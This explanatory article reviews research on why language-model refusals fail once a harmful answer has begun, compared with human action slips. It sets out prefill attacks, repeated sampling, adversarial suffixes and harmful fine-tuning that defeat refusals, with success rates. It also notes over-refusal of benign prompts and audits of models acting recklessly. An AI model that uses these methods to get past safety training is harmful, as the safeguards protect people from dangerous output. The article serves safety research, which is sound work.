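# Refusals that fail mid-generation, compared with human action slips

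## What does it mean for a refusal to fail partway through an answer?

A language model refuses when it declines to do what someone has asked, usually in the first words of its answer. Developers train chat models such as Claude, Llama and Gemma to refuse requests that could lead to serious harm. A known weakness of this training is that a model that would refuse a request at the start of an answer will often continue a harmful answer that has already begun, whether another person supplied the opening words or the model wrote them. Momentum is the tendency of an answer, once begun, to continue in the same direction.

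People make mistakes that look similar. A driver who means to stop at a shop on the way home misses the turning and drives straight home out of habit. Psychologists call this a capture error. We need to know how a model produces answers and refusals to judge how far the similarity goes.

### How a model writes an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. At every step it takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, often with an element of chance, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, the probability of the whole answer is the product of these single steps:

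$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. The model's earlier words are therefore input to its later ones, just as the request is. Ordinary generation only adds text, so a model that has written a bad sentence cannot delete it and can at most retract it afterwards.

Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text, only to predict the next token. At this stage it has had no training in following instructions or in refusing. To turn it into a chat model, they train it further on examples laid out as messages between a user and an assistant. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who run open models with the company's software, stresses that such a conversation is still one sequence of tokens. Special control tokens show where each message starts and who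 is speaking. The formats vary even between closely related models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model but mark their turns differently, and either would do far worse with the wrong marks.

The assistant header is the group of special tokens that marks where the model's turn begins. The software adds it after the user's message, and the model continues from there. Hugging Face warns that without these tokens, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. So a chat model replies because the text it is continuing has reached a point where a reply comes next.

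Refusal comes from the later training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared two base models with their safety-trained versions on 330 harmful instructions. The base version of Meta's Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and the safety-trained version to none. For Google's Gemma-7B, the rate was 85.4% for the base version and 2.1% for the safety-trained one. The refusals nearly always began the same way. The safety-trained Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a safety-trained Gemma opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

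The data developers use to train models encourages this uniformity. A template in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) requires each safety-training response to begin with a refusal statement, moved from elsewhere in the response if necessary, and asks for at least two sentences of explanation after it.

Safety training rarely includes refusals that come after a harmful start, and Qi and colleagues give two reasons. First, people who write example answers would not naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. Second, reinforcement learning uses a score to reward or penalise answers that the model itself has written. A model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for continuing one. They call the result shallow alignment, meaning that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

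### What a prefill is and what people use it for

A prefill is text that someone other than the model puts at the start of its answer, for the model to continue. Normally the software closes the user's message, adds the assistant header and leaves the rest to the model. With a prefill, the software also adds the prefill after the header and omits the token that would close the assistant's message, so the model's first new token continues the prefill. In the notation above, the model now draws its answer from $\pi(y \mid x, s)$, where $s$ is the prefill, and the expression has no term for who wrote $s$.

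Most uses of prefilling are routine and practical. In Hugging Face's example, a user asks for an answer in JSON, a rigid format that other programs can read. The programmer supplies the opening bracket and the first field's label, and the model fills in the value and continues in the same format. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and with some of them programmers can prefill the working too.

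Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, used to recommend prefill. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* showed developers how to get JSON without introductory text and how to keep the model in character during a role-play. *Prompting best practices*, the company's current guide, adds other past uses, including resuming an interrupted answer, refreshing the model's context in a long conversation, and avoiding unnecessary refusals. Developers could use a few supplied words to get past over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request, but this same property makes prefill dangerous when the request is harmful.

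Starting with Claude 4.6, Anthropic's models no longer accept a prefill on the last assistant turn, though earlier ones still do. To resume a broken-off answer, developers should now quote the end of it in the user's message and ask the model to continue. The model receives the same words, but in the user's turn, before the assistant header. The change protects only models that people use through Anthropic's service. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machine controls what follows the header.

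Safety testers also use prefill. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) took harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens from a model they had trained to misbehave. They cut each answer after a chosen number of tokens, gave the piece to the model under test as the start of its own answer, and searched the next 50 tokens for a refusal. The generation depth is the number of answer tokens already in place, so it is zero immediately after the user's message. Strong models rarely write long harmful passages on their own, so a tester has to supply the first 500 tokens to see what happens at a depth of 500.

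### Three ways for an answer to get past a refusal

A harmless case shows the differences. Suppose a bookshop runs an assistant for readers of detective novels and instructs it never to reveal the murderer. When a reader asks who did it, the assistant normally says it can't give away the ending and offers to discuss the characters. This refusal comes from an instruction rather than safety training, but it too appears in the opening words.

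If the shop's software lets a reader write the start of the assistant's answer, the reader can begin it with half a sentence of plot summary. That text takes the place where the model would have written its refusal, so the model completes the sentence and names the murderer.

The model may also begin to comply without anyone editing its answer. The first token the software picks may happen to open a plot summary, which then continues to the last chapter. If the assistant refuses 99 times in 100, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 readers gets the ending is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Qi and colleagues describe the same effect with harmful requests, where a model has a considerable chance of giving a harmful answer instead of its usual refusal if it is sampled enough times and with enough variation in the settings that govern randomness. A carefully worded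 request can also make a compliant opening more probable. The resulting answer still belongs with those the model starts by itself, since the model wrote every word, but it is a less clear example because the request encouraged it.

A model can begin to refuse a request and then fail to sustain the refusal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) tested a code-writing model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, on 110 harmful requests after further training on harmful material. The paper reports that the model could produce harmful text even when it had initially assigned a high probability to refusing.

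Pressure can build up over earlier turns of a conversation instead. The reader of detective novels works up to the ending by asking about the first chapter, then the suspects' alibis, then what the detective noticed in the library, and each reply gives away slightly more. When the reader finally asks about the last page, the conversation already contains several replies that come close to the secret. Earlier turns are part of the text that the model continues, so they affect the next reply. But that reply starts at a generation depth of zero, after a fresh assistant header, where there is still room for a refusal. An experiment on half-written answers does not directly measure this situation.

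The distinction between text supplied to a model and text it wrote itself is not always clear. According to Anthropic, developers who can no longer prefill Claude's final answer can still add assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation, so an earlier turn may contain a reply the model never wrote. The distinction still matters for interpreting the evidence. Many experiments use prefill because it gives exact control over the wording and length of an opening, but their results need separate support before anyone applies them to answers a model began on its own. Blocking prefills also doesn't prevent refusals from failing in those answers.

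### Slips, mistakes and capture errors

The psychologist Donald Norman's *Errors in Human Performance* (1980) sorts human errors by the stage at which they arise. Its main distinction is between slips and mistakes. A slip is an action that departs from what the person intended. A mistake is an error in the intention itself, so a person can carry out a plan perfectly and still go wrong. A capture error is a slip in which a more frequent or better-learned sequence takes over from a similar intended one.

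Reason's chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* uses medical examples to distinguish slips from mistakes. A physician who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while one who adjusts a dose with the wrong formula has made a mistake, even if they do the calculation carefully.

The example of the driver who misses the shop comes from *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981). The route to the fish store is almost the same as the route from the university to the driver's house, and if the plan to turn off is not active enough at the critical junction, he ends up "home, fishless". Norman also repeats a story from William James about absent-minded people who go to the bedroom to dress for dinner, but take off one garment after another and get into bed, as they usually do after undressing.

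The comparison with language models is tempting because in both cases the sequence continues despite what seems to be some recognition that it is wrong. *The Psychology of Slips* (Sellen and Norman, 1992) quotes a person who planned to lock the door without putting the chain on, but put it on anyway, "all the while thinking that it wasn't what I wanted to do".

Zhang and colleagues note that a model will often identify its previous answer as harmful when asked. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property such as harmfulness. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found that such a probe still classified the request as harmful even when a prefill had made refusals collapse. This is partly structural, because the prefill comes after the request and cannot change what the model has already computed from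 the request.

The person and the model "know better" in rather different senses. The person with the door chain noticed the error while making it. The model admits its error afterwards, in reply to a new question, and a researcher has to extract a probe reading. Neither the admission nor the reading shows that anything inside the model was checking the answer against a goal as it was being written, the way the person seems to have checked their action.

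The comparison therefore raises questions about both models and people. How much of a refusal survives once an answer has begun, and what inside the model keeps the answer going? What causes a capture error, and how do people catch one halfway through? Does a failed refusal count as a slip, given that the definition of a slip depends on an intention? Other questions are practical. Can a model detect that it is continuing words it did not generate? Can training produce mid-response recovery, in which a model stops partway through a harmful answer and turns to a safe one? Could a check during generation stop harmful answers without also cutting off harmless ones? What, if anything, can people who design refusals learn from the long effort to design equipment and procedures that tolerate human slips?

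## How much of a refusal survives once an answer has begun?

In June 2024, Qi and colleagues measured where in an answer safety training changes a model's predictions. They paired each of 330 harmful instructions with a harmful answer from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo that no longer refused. At each token position in these answers, they calculated how far a base model's probabilities for the next token differed from those of its safety-trained version.

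### Where safety training changes the model

Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. At position $k$ of an answer $y$ to a request $x$, it is

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

where $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. In words, take each possible next token, divide the safety-trained model's probability by the base model's, and take the logarithm. Then average the results, giving more weight to the tokens that the safety-trained model favours. The divergence is zero where the two models agree exactly.

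Suppose an answer can start with only two tokens, one of which opens a refusal. If the safety-trained model gives that token a probability of 98% and the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is about 2.16 (using natural logarithms). If they later give some token 60% and 50%, the divergence there is only about 0.02.

For both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. A few words into a harmful answer, a model that would have refused at the start predicted the next token much as its base model did.

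Ordinary testing can miss this, as an extreme case from the same paper shows. Write $h$ for a harmful answer and $h_1$ for its first token. Then

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If training pushes the first factor to zero, the whole answer has probability zero even if the second factor is still one. In that case, a tester who only sends requests and reads the replies will never see the harmful answer, but anyone who can supply $h_1$ will see it every time.

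The KL curve has two weaknesses as evidence. It compares a base model with a chat model, so it reflects everything that later training changed, including style and instruction following. Long passages also limit what can plausibly come next, which might make any two competent models agree more as an answer goes on. The second weakness is less serious, because a Llama model that Qi and colleagues trained further on examples of recovery diverged from the base model much more at later positions of the same texts.

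Another experiment tests the importance of the opening tokens more directly. Anyone with a copy of an open model can fine-tune it, or train it a little further on their own examples. Fine-tuning the safety-trained Llama on 100 harmful examples changed its predictions most at the start of the answer, and after six small updates it gave harmful answers to 87.9% of the test requests. Qi and colleagues then changed the training rule to strongly resist changes to the first five tokens and only weakly resist later ones. In the full version of this attack, ordinary fine-tuning produced harmful answers 88.9% of the time for Llama and 81.6% for Gemma. The new rule cut these rates to 4.6% and 1.9%. Most of the damage from the attack was therefore in those five positions. Protecting them preserves the model's existing refusals but does not help it stop a harmful answer that has already continued beyond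 them.

### What the opening words decide

If safety training mostly changes the opening of a response, a base model should look safe when given a suitable one. Qi and colleagues tested this by prefilling base models with the first words of a refusal. The table gives the share of harmful instructions that still got a harmful answer.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
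| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the longest opening, the Gemma base model gave fewer harmful answers than the safety-trained Gemma gave without an opening (2.1%). The researchers attribute this to the base model having already learned from ordinary writing that text which begins by declining usually goes on to decline. The bare apology was the least effective opening, perhaps because an answer that starts with "I apologize" can still go on to give help.

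A model's tendency to continue what it has started therefore sustains refusals as well as harmful answers. A developer can make a model refuse reliably by making a refusal opening very likely and relying on the base model's existing tendencies for the rest. This doesn't teach the model what to do after a different opening.

The reverse test prefilled the safety-trained Llama's reply with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and GPT-4 judged whether the continuation was harmful. The share judged harmful rose from zero without a prefill to 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty. Nearly three quarters of the total rise came from the first five tokens, and doubling the prefill from twenty to forty tokens added less than one percentage point.

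The remaining 43% probably weren't all refusals that survived. Even the Llama base model reached only 68.6%, presumably in part because a small model can't always produce a usable answer. The two models' figures aren't strictly comparable, since the base model had no harmful opening to continue, but they suggest that forty tokens removed most of the protection that training had added.

The results above concern words that someone else supplied, but Qi and colleagues also have two less direct results on answers that a model starts itself. When they sampled the safety-trained Llama repeatedly under varied randomness settings, it gave harmful answers to 54.9% of the same instructions and to 84.3% of the requests in another collection, MaliciousInstruct. They also tried an automated attack that searches for text to add to the user's message. The search is designed only to make an affirmative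 opening more likely, yet the attack produced harmful answers to 65.6% of the requests in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

Both results fit the idea that a model that happens to start badly tends to continue that way. But neither isolates the effect of the opening the way prefill does, because unusual randomness settings affect every token of an answer, and the extra text in the user's message stays in context throughout.

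### Refusal hundreds of tokens in

Forty tokens is about two sentences. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues used prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. They generated the harmful text with a GPT model that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service until it complied with every request in AdvBench and three other collections. They tested nine open models and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released in May 2025.

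A prefill of 25 tokens cut the open models' refusal rate on AdvBench from about 100% to below 10%. This included gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, which was then a few months old. With a 500-token prefill, Google's Gemma-2-9B refused 0.4% of the AdvBench requests, 1.3% of those in HEx-PHI (the collection Qi and colleagues used) and none in the other two test sets.

Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same pattern, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a strong, deeply aligned model. Its refusal rate on AdvBench was below 25% with a 100-token prefill, and across all four collections the rate fell towards 0–15% as the prefills grew longer. Some of the 100- to 200-token prefills that worked on Claude contained only generic material. The model supplied the harmful detail itself, in some cases for more than 4,000 tokens.

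These figures are for models without added defences. The same study tested ways of interrupting an answer from outside, and those worked far better.

Longer prefills also tend to be more specific, because the first lines of an answer mostly announce what is coming and the details arrive later. A curve of refusal against prefill depth therefore can't show whether a model stops refusing because of the amount of text or its specificity. However, refusal collapses within 25 tokens, so neither a long prefill nor much detail is needed to stop it.

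A refusal also prevents less harm the later it comes. After 25 tokens, it prevents nearly all the harm. By 2,500 tokens, roughly two thirds of a typical answer has been written, so even a perfect refusal rate would leave the reader with most of the material.

### What a search for refusal phrases misses

Zhang and colleagues detected refusals by searching for set phrases such as "I cannot". This method is easy to run and treats every model alike, but it can miss refusals in which a model changes the subject, gives a harmless version of what the user wanted, or stops after 60 tokens. It can also count a refusal when a model writes "I cannot" and then answers anyway, or uses the words for some other purpose.

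A continuation without a refusal phrase may not be harmful either, since it may be vague, repetitive or wrong. GPT-4's judgements in the Llama experiment come closer to measuring harm, though they depend on GPT-4 being a good judge. A refusal rate near zero and a harmfulness rate of 57% can therefore describe similar behaviour. None of these errors seems large enough to explain a fall from 100% to below 10%, since the same phrases caught nearly every refusal when there was no prefill. They matter more when the differences between models are small, or when a model tends to recover gradually or politely instead of with a stock phrase.

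*RefusalBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to biological research prompts, counts both direct and indirect refusals. Its results show that a refusal rate can be a poor measure of safety. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the prompts that the benchmark classes as benign. Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% of all prompts in the standard framing and 86.7% in another. *RefusalBench* measures answers from their first word, so it doesn't show how refusal changes with depth. But a depth curve starts from a refusal rate of this kind, which can vary widely for reasons unrelated to what happens mid-answer.

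Models also differ in how often they refuse without a prefill. Kwon, who likewise matched answers against a fixed list of refusal phrases, found that the small open model SmolLM2 refused only 63% of plainly harmful requests without one, while the other three models refused nearly all of them. A low refusal rate after a prefill is therefore weaker evidence of the prefill's effect when the model refused less often to begin with.

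### Newer models

The most detailed recent figures from a developer concern a different test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes an automated audit of about 4,100 investigations per model. One AI model acts as the investigator and tries to draw out bad behaviour, and another scores the results on several dozen measures. For the measure called "full-turn prefill susceptibility", the investigator inserts harmful turns written in the voice of the model under test into the conversation, then checks what the model does next.

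Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Claude Opus 5, but less susceptible than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. New releases have not always improved on earlier ones, and when Anthropic introduced Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model was slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic cautions that absolute scores in its audit partly reflect the choice of scenarios and are mainly useful for comparing models. Some investigations also prefilled the model's private reasoning, which commercial users can't do.

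A full-turn prefill is a finished message, after which the model starts a new reply. The test therefore resembles the reader of detective novels who works up to the ending over several turns, not a reply that begins with half a sentence of plot summary. Anthropic draws the same distinction and says that prefilling an incomplete final turn is more powerful. Outside users generally can't do this with its newer models, so the company has a reason to concentrate on full turns.

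In some of the audit's tests, the investigator also takes real working sessions in which a model had already begun to act destructively or recklessly, and explores how they might continue. Anthropic uses such material sparingly, partly because one model's transcript is unlike what a newer model would have written. The same objection applies to giving GPT's answers to Claude or Gemma.

Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the model's system card, lists another automated behavioural audit among the tests. An audit score ranks models against each other but doesn't give the share of refusals that survive at 25 or 500 tokens. The curves that do give that share come from models released by 2025. Later training may have changed the numbers considerably, so they can't support a claim about the strongest models of late 2026.

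For open-weight models, a 2026 survey by Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine found that prefills remained widely effective.

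## What keeps a started answer going inside the model?

Researchers who have a copy of an open-weight model can record its internal activations while it writes, alter some of them, and see whether the answer changes. Kwon used this access to find out how a prefill defeats refusal. Most of the experiments used harmful requests from AdvBench and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model with about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The model refused all of the requests without a prefill, but only 3 in 100 with a short affirmative one.

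A model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are the activations that Kwon read and changed. A token's vector can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so a prefill, which comes after the request, doesn't change the vectors for the request.

### The harm reading and its influence

Kwon's probe gives each request a harm score between 0 and 1. The harmful requests that the model answered under the prefill averaged 0.975, while harmless requests averaged 0.055. The attack therefore didn't succeed by finding requests that the model had failed to register as harmful. (Kwon's practical suggestion is to put a monitor at this point.)

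These scores don't show whether the harm reading influences the answer, because the model answered almost every request. Kwon therefore tried a weaker opening, after which the model refused 41 of 70 requests and answered 29. In a random pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. Chance would be 50%, and neither the length of a request nor its number of alarming words predicted refusal much better than that. The harm reading seems to push the model towards refusal, and a strong prefill outweighs it. But 70 requests is a small sample, and Kwon didn't hold their topic or severity fixed.

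### Putting refusal back

If the harm reading has too little effect on the words being written, strengthening it there should bring refusals back. The probe supplies a direction $\hat{d}$ along which the activations for harmful and harmless requests differ. Kwon added this direction to the activations of the response tokens in one middle layer:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\, c\, \hat{d}$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation at response position $i$, $c$ is the typical size of an activation in that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. At $\alpha = 1$ the model refused 48% of the harmful requests despite the prefill. Random directions of the same size restored refusals on 14% of them on average, and one restored refusals on 60%, so part of the recovery comes from disturbing the model in any direction.

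Kwon also tried a cruder intervention, which shows how misleading such disturbance can be. Replacing the whole activation at the start of the response with the average activation from harmful requests brought refusals back to about 100%. The average from harmless requests had the same effect, so disrupting the continuation was enough to make this model refuse.

To find out where the harm signal matters, Kwon examined the four-token prefill and the 18 tokens the model wrote after it. Adding the harm direction over the first half of this 22-token window restored refusal in 42% of cases, about as much as adding it over the whole window (41%). Adding it over the second half restored refusal in 6%, even at double strength. The second half begins only about eight tokens after the prefill, so the experiment doesn't cover answers that are hundreds of tokens long.

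Kwon had to add the direction to the prefill's own tokens to restore many refusals. Adding it only to the tokens the model had written restored at most 3%. The intervention was also less effective when the prefill committed the model more firmly to answering. It restored up to 86% of refusals after a very short opening, but 12% or less after a longer one that promised detailed help.

Kwon got a stronger result by transplanting the model's own refusing state. This meant averaging the activations over the first few generated tokens when the model was refusing, subtracting the average from when it was complying after a prefill, and adding the difference to new answers:

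$$d_{\text{reverse}} = s_{\text{refusing}} - s_{\text{complying}}$$

Kwon calculated the difference from 260 requests and tested it on 100 others. Applied over the early part of the response, it restored refusal in 74% of cases, while a random vector of the same size restored none. On Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, the figures were 69% and 2%. The transplant had little effect on harmless requests, raising refusals from 12% to 18%.

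The transplant worked much better than the harm direction, so registering a request as harmful and being in the middle of a refusal are probably different internal states. A refusing model normally enters the refusal state within its first few words, but a prefill supplies those words, so the state doesn't form.

Kwon found no single component that acts as a switch for refusal. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 336 attention heads, the units that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and turning off any one of them left its refusals intact. Kwon didn't test individual neurons, so a compact mechanism could still exist among them.

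### Cutting the answer off from its opening

Attention is the most direct route by which a prefill can affect later words. When a model computes a new token, each attention head takes a weighted average of information from the tokens so far. The weight on token $j$ is

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

where $s_j$ is a score for how relevant that token is. Kwon added $\ln(1-\lambda)$ to the scores of the prefill tokens, which multiplies each $e^{s_j}$ by $1-\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the prefill tokens get no weight, and the weights on all the other tokens grow to fill the gap.

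Kwon cut attention to the prefill in the first half of the generated text. The prefill normally received only about 8% of the attention there, so as a control Kwon removed an equal amount from other tokens in the prompt. The cut raised refusals from 3% to 24%, while refusals were 1% in the control. An automatic check found harmful instructions in 51% of answers before the cut and 18% after it, compared with 50% in the control. Making the cut only in the later tokens, or halving the attention instead of removing it, had almost no effect.

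The model computes its first new token at the last token of the prefill, so this cut comes too late to affect how the harmful continuation begins. It tests what keeps an answer going once it has started. The model can still attend to the words it has just written, which may be why most answers still contained no refusal.

The recovery might happen because the prefill suppresses a safety mechanism, which starts working again when the suppression stops. Or the prefill might just make one kind of continuation likely, as any opening does. Kwon tested these explanations by repeating the cut on the base model, which has no trained refusal to suppress.

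The base model's harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In the base version of the larger Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% in the control. The base model depended on the opening in much the same way as the chat model, which suggests that prefills work mainly through ordinary text continuation. If they worked mainly by disabling a safety mechanism, the cut should have made little difference to a model without one. Safety training does affect what happens when the opening loses its influence, because the chat model then sometimes refuses, whereas the base model just produces worse text.

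The base-model result doesn't rule out a smaller effect of safety training as well. Kwon measured where the probability went when the cut made the compliant continuation less likely:

$$\text{concentration} = \frac{\Delta p_{\text{refuse}}}{-\Delta p_{\text{comply}}}$$

In the chat model, 0.24 of the lost probability went to words that begin a refusal, compared with 0.03 in the base model. Safety training had therefore left some tendency to refuse in the middle of the answer. This measure can't show whether the prefill had been suppressing the refusal or whether refusal was just the next most likely continuation.

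In another test, Kwon began the model's answers to harmful requests with agreeable text about a harmless subject. The model gave no harmful instructions and almost never refused. An agreeable tone is therefore not enough to produce them, because the model continues with whatever the opening introduced.

Kwon, an independent researcher working alone, ran the full set of experiments only on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini. Some results change with model size. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B still refused 24% of requests after the prefill, and cutting its attention to the prefill didn't raise that figure. The cut did remove the harmful instructions, which remained in 23% of the control answers. A prefill also removed most refusals in a 14-billion-parameter model, but Kwon didn't run the attention experiment on it, and the largest current models may work differently.

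Kwon counted refusals by matching phrases, which has the problems described earlier. To check the main result, Kwon read 48 answers that contained no refusal phrase and judged 45 of them harmful, so the collapse of refusal is real. The recovery figures are less exact because, when Kwon added the harm direction, many of the answers without a refusal phrase were harmless evasions that the count missed.

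### Waiting for the end of the sentence

In March 2025, Anthropic published an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, came to refuse late in an answer that nobody had prefilled. Its researchers broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that tend to correspond to a recognisable concept, and mapped which features contributed to each word of the answer.

The request was harmful, but its wording disguised the key term, so Haiku had to assemble the term from pieces. Haiku wrote the term, gave a sentence of harmful information, and then refused to continue. It refused late partly because it recognized the harm late. Haiku had produced the pieces of the term separately, without combining them internally into the concept, and the features for harmful requests stayed mostly inactive until it had restated the request in its own words. When the researchers activated a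 feature for the specific harmful act as soon as the term appeared, Haiku refused at once, but activating features for the dangerous object in general never made refusal the most likely response.

Recognizing the harmful request didn't make Haiku stop answering, however. After Haiku had restated the request, the features for the harmful act were about 80% as strong as when someone asked directly, but the chance of an immediate refusal was only about 5%. Once Haiku began giving details, it nearly always finished the clause or sentence. Stopping earlier would have left the sentence ungrammatical.

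The refusal began with "However", at the start of the next sentence. Features that mark a new sentence had combined with features for harmful requests to produce that word. When the researchers set the new-sentence features to zero and held the model's attention weights fixed, Haiku mostly dropped "However" and refused directly, but it continued to comply when they let the attention weights change. The start of a sentence therefore seems to matter because it changes which earlier tokens the model attends to, and this kind of map can't trace how that happens.

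Sentence boundaries may also have affected Kwon's results. An 18-token continuation often ends before its first full stop, so adding the harm direction in the second half would usually have interrupted a sentence. Kwon's experiment doesn't show whether adding it at the next sentence boundary would work better.

A month later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reported that grammatical coherence can also keep a refusal going. The prompt was a harmless question about how to detect a dangerous device, with the device's name spelled in an unusual way. Haiku refused, saying that it didn't give advice about creating such devices, though the question was only about detecting one.

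The researchers traced the word "creating". By the time Haiku reached it, the sentence had already begun as a refusal and needed something to refuse. The map suggested that Haiku had combined the device with the kind of act it normally declines to help with. Two interventions supported this account:

- When the researchers suppressed the features for the device, the features behind "creating" fell to 1% of their original activation. Haiku completed the sentence with a different thing that it does refuse to do, which was identifying particular people.
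- When they suppressed the features for refusing, the features behind "creating" disappeared. Haiku completed the sentence with an accurate description of the harmless question.

Even in the second case the sentence was a refusal, because its opening words were already written. This fits what Qi and colleagues found when they gave base models the first words of an apology, and it again suggests that the tendency to continue a started answer isn't a fault in the safety training.

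Anthropic asks readers to treat the April results as they would a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting. Both analyses cover only a handful of prompts, on a model the company has since replaced several times. The April map also doesn't show why Haiku began to refuse the harmless question. The interventions show causes within these examples, but not how often the end of a sentence determines whether the model refuses.

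### Early in time or early in the text

The models discussed so far write from left to right, so experiments on them can't show whether an opening matters because it was fixed early or because of its position. Researchers can separate the two with diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks. At each step, the model predicts a token for every blank at once, keeps some of those predictions, and uses them to improve its guesses for the rest. It may fix a word near the end of the answer before one near the beginning.

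In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied two such models, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion). Before generation began, they fixed a short phrase somewhere in a 128-token answer, then let the model fill in the rest. The phrase either agreed to a harmful request or refused it. They used an automatic classifier to label each answer as safe or unsafe. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers by the phrase's position in the answer.

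| Model and phrase | No phrase | Start | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA chat, agreeing | 1.3 | 93.9 | 71.9 | 51.1 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
| Dream chat, agreeing | 1.9 | 74.1 | 31.6 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| LLaDA base, refusing | 86.3 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Dream base, refusing | 66.5 | 10.9 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 48.6 | 60.4 |

Position matters, since every row shows the largest effect at the start, but so does the timing of a commitment. An agreeing phrase three quarters of the way through LLaDA's answer still raised the unsafe rate from 1.3% to 29.7%, because the model had to write the rest of the answer around it. Wang and colleagues conclude that early commitments affect safety wherever they appear in the answer. This conclusion fits LLaDA better than Dream, whose chat version was almost unaffected by a phrase in the second half.

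They also varied the timing by making the model commit to a refusal word at a chosen step, if that word was already its top prediction for some blank. In the base models, doing this in the first few steps made answers safer, but doing it after step 8 had little effect. In the chat models, the benefit had largely gone by steps 16 to 32. By then the models had settled so much of the surrounding text that a single refusal word made little difference.

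In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers and 96% of Dream's, a refusal word was at some stage the model's top prediction for one of the first 16 positions. LLaDA committed to a refusal word in only 4% of these answers, and Dream in 2%. In LLaDA's unsafe answers, the refusal signal lasted an average of 7 steps before the model committed to a token, compared with 21 steps in safe ones. A model can therefore come close to refusing and still produce a harmful answer, because it commits to other words first.

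Harmful material tends to last once a model has committed to it. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) followed tokens in LLaDA whose activations looked harmful when the model committed to them. In successful attacks, 80% of them still looked harmful 32 steps later, and 72% did after 96 steps. Some of this persistence occurs because standard generation never replaces a committed token, but most of the activations still looked harmful even though they could have changed as the surrounding text filled in.

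In a diffusion model, a phrase fixed in the middle of an answer influences the words before it as well as those after it. An ordinary model never has later text to guide what it writes, so the comparison between the two is limited. The experiments support the general idea that whatever text is fixed first constrains the rest, but they can't show how much of a prefill's effect in Claude or Llama comes from timing.

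### Errors that breed errors

If this momentum is a general property of text continuation, it should also appear in harmless tasks when nobody is attacking the model. Long, repetitive tasks can test this. Some failures are expected, since a model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would complete 69 steps without an error only about half the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that the accuracy of individual steps falls as a task goes on. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They scored each addition separately, so an earlier wrong total didn't automatically make later turns wrong.

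To separate the effects of conversation length and earlier errors on the decline, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the largest models were almost perfect. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. Length affected larger models less, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy, even at hundreds of billions of parameters.

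The researchers attribute the result to the model's training to predict likely text, which leads it to predict more mistakes after a record full of them. Picking up patterns from context is normally useful because it lets a model learn a task from a few examples. The researchers contrast the result with people, who usually get better at a task by repeating it.

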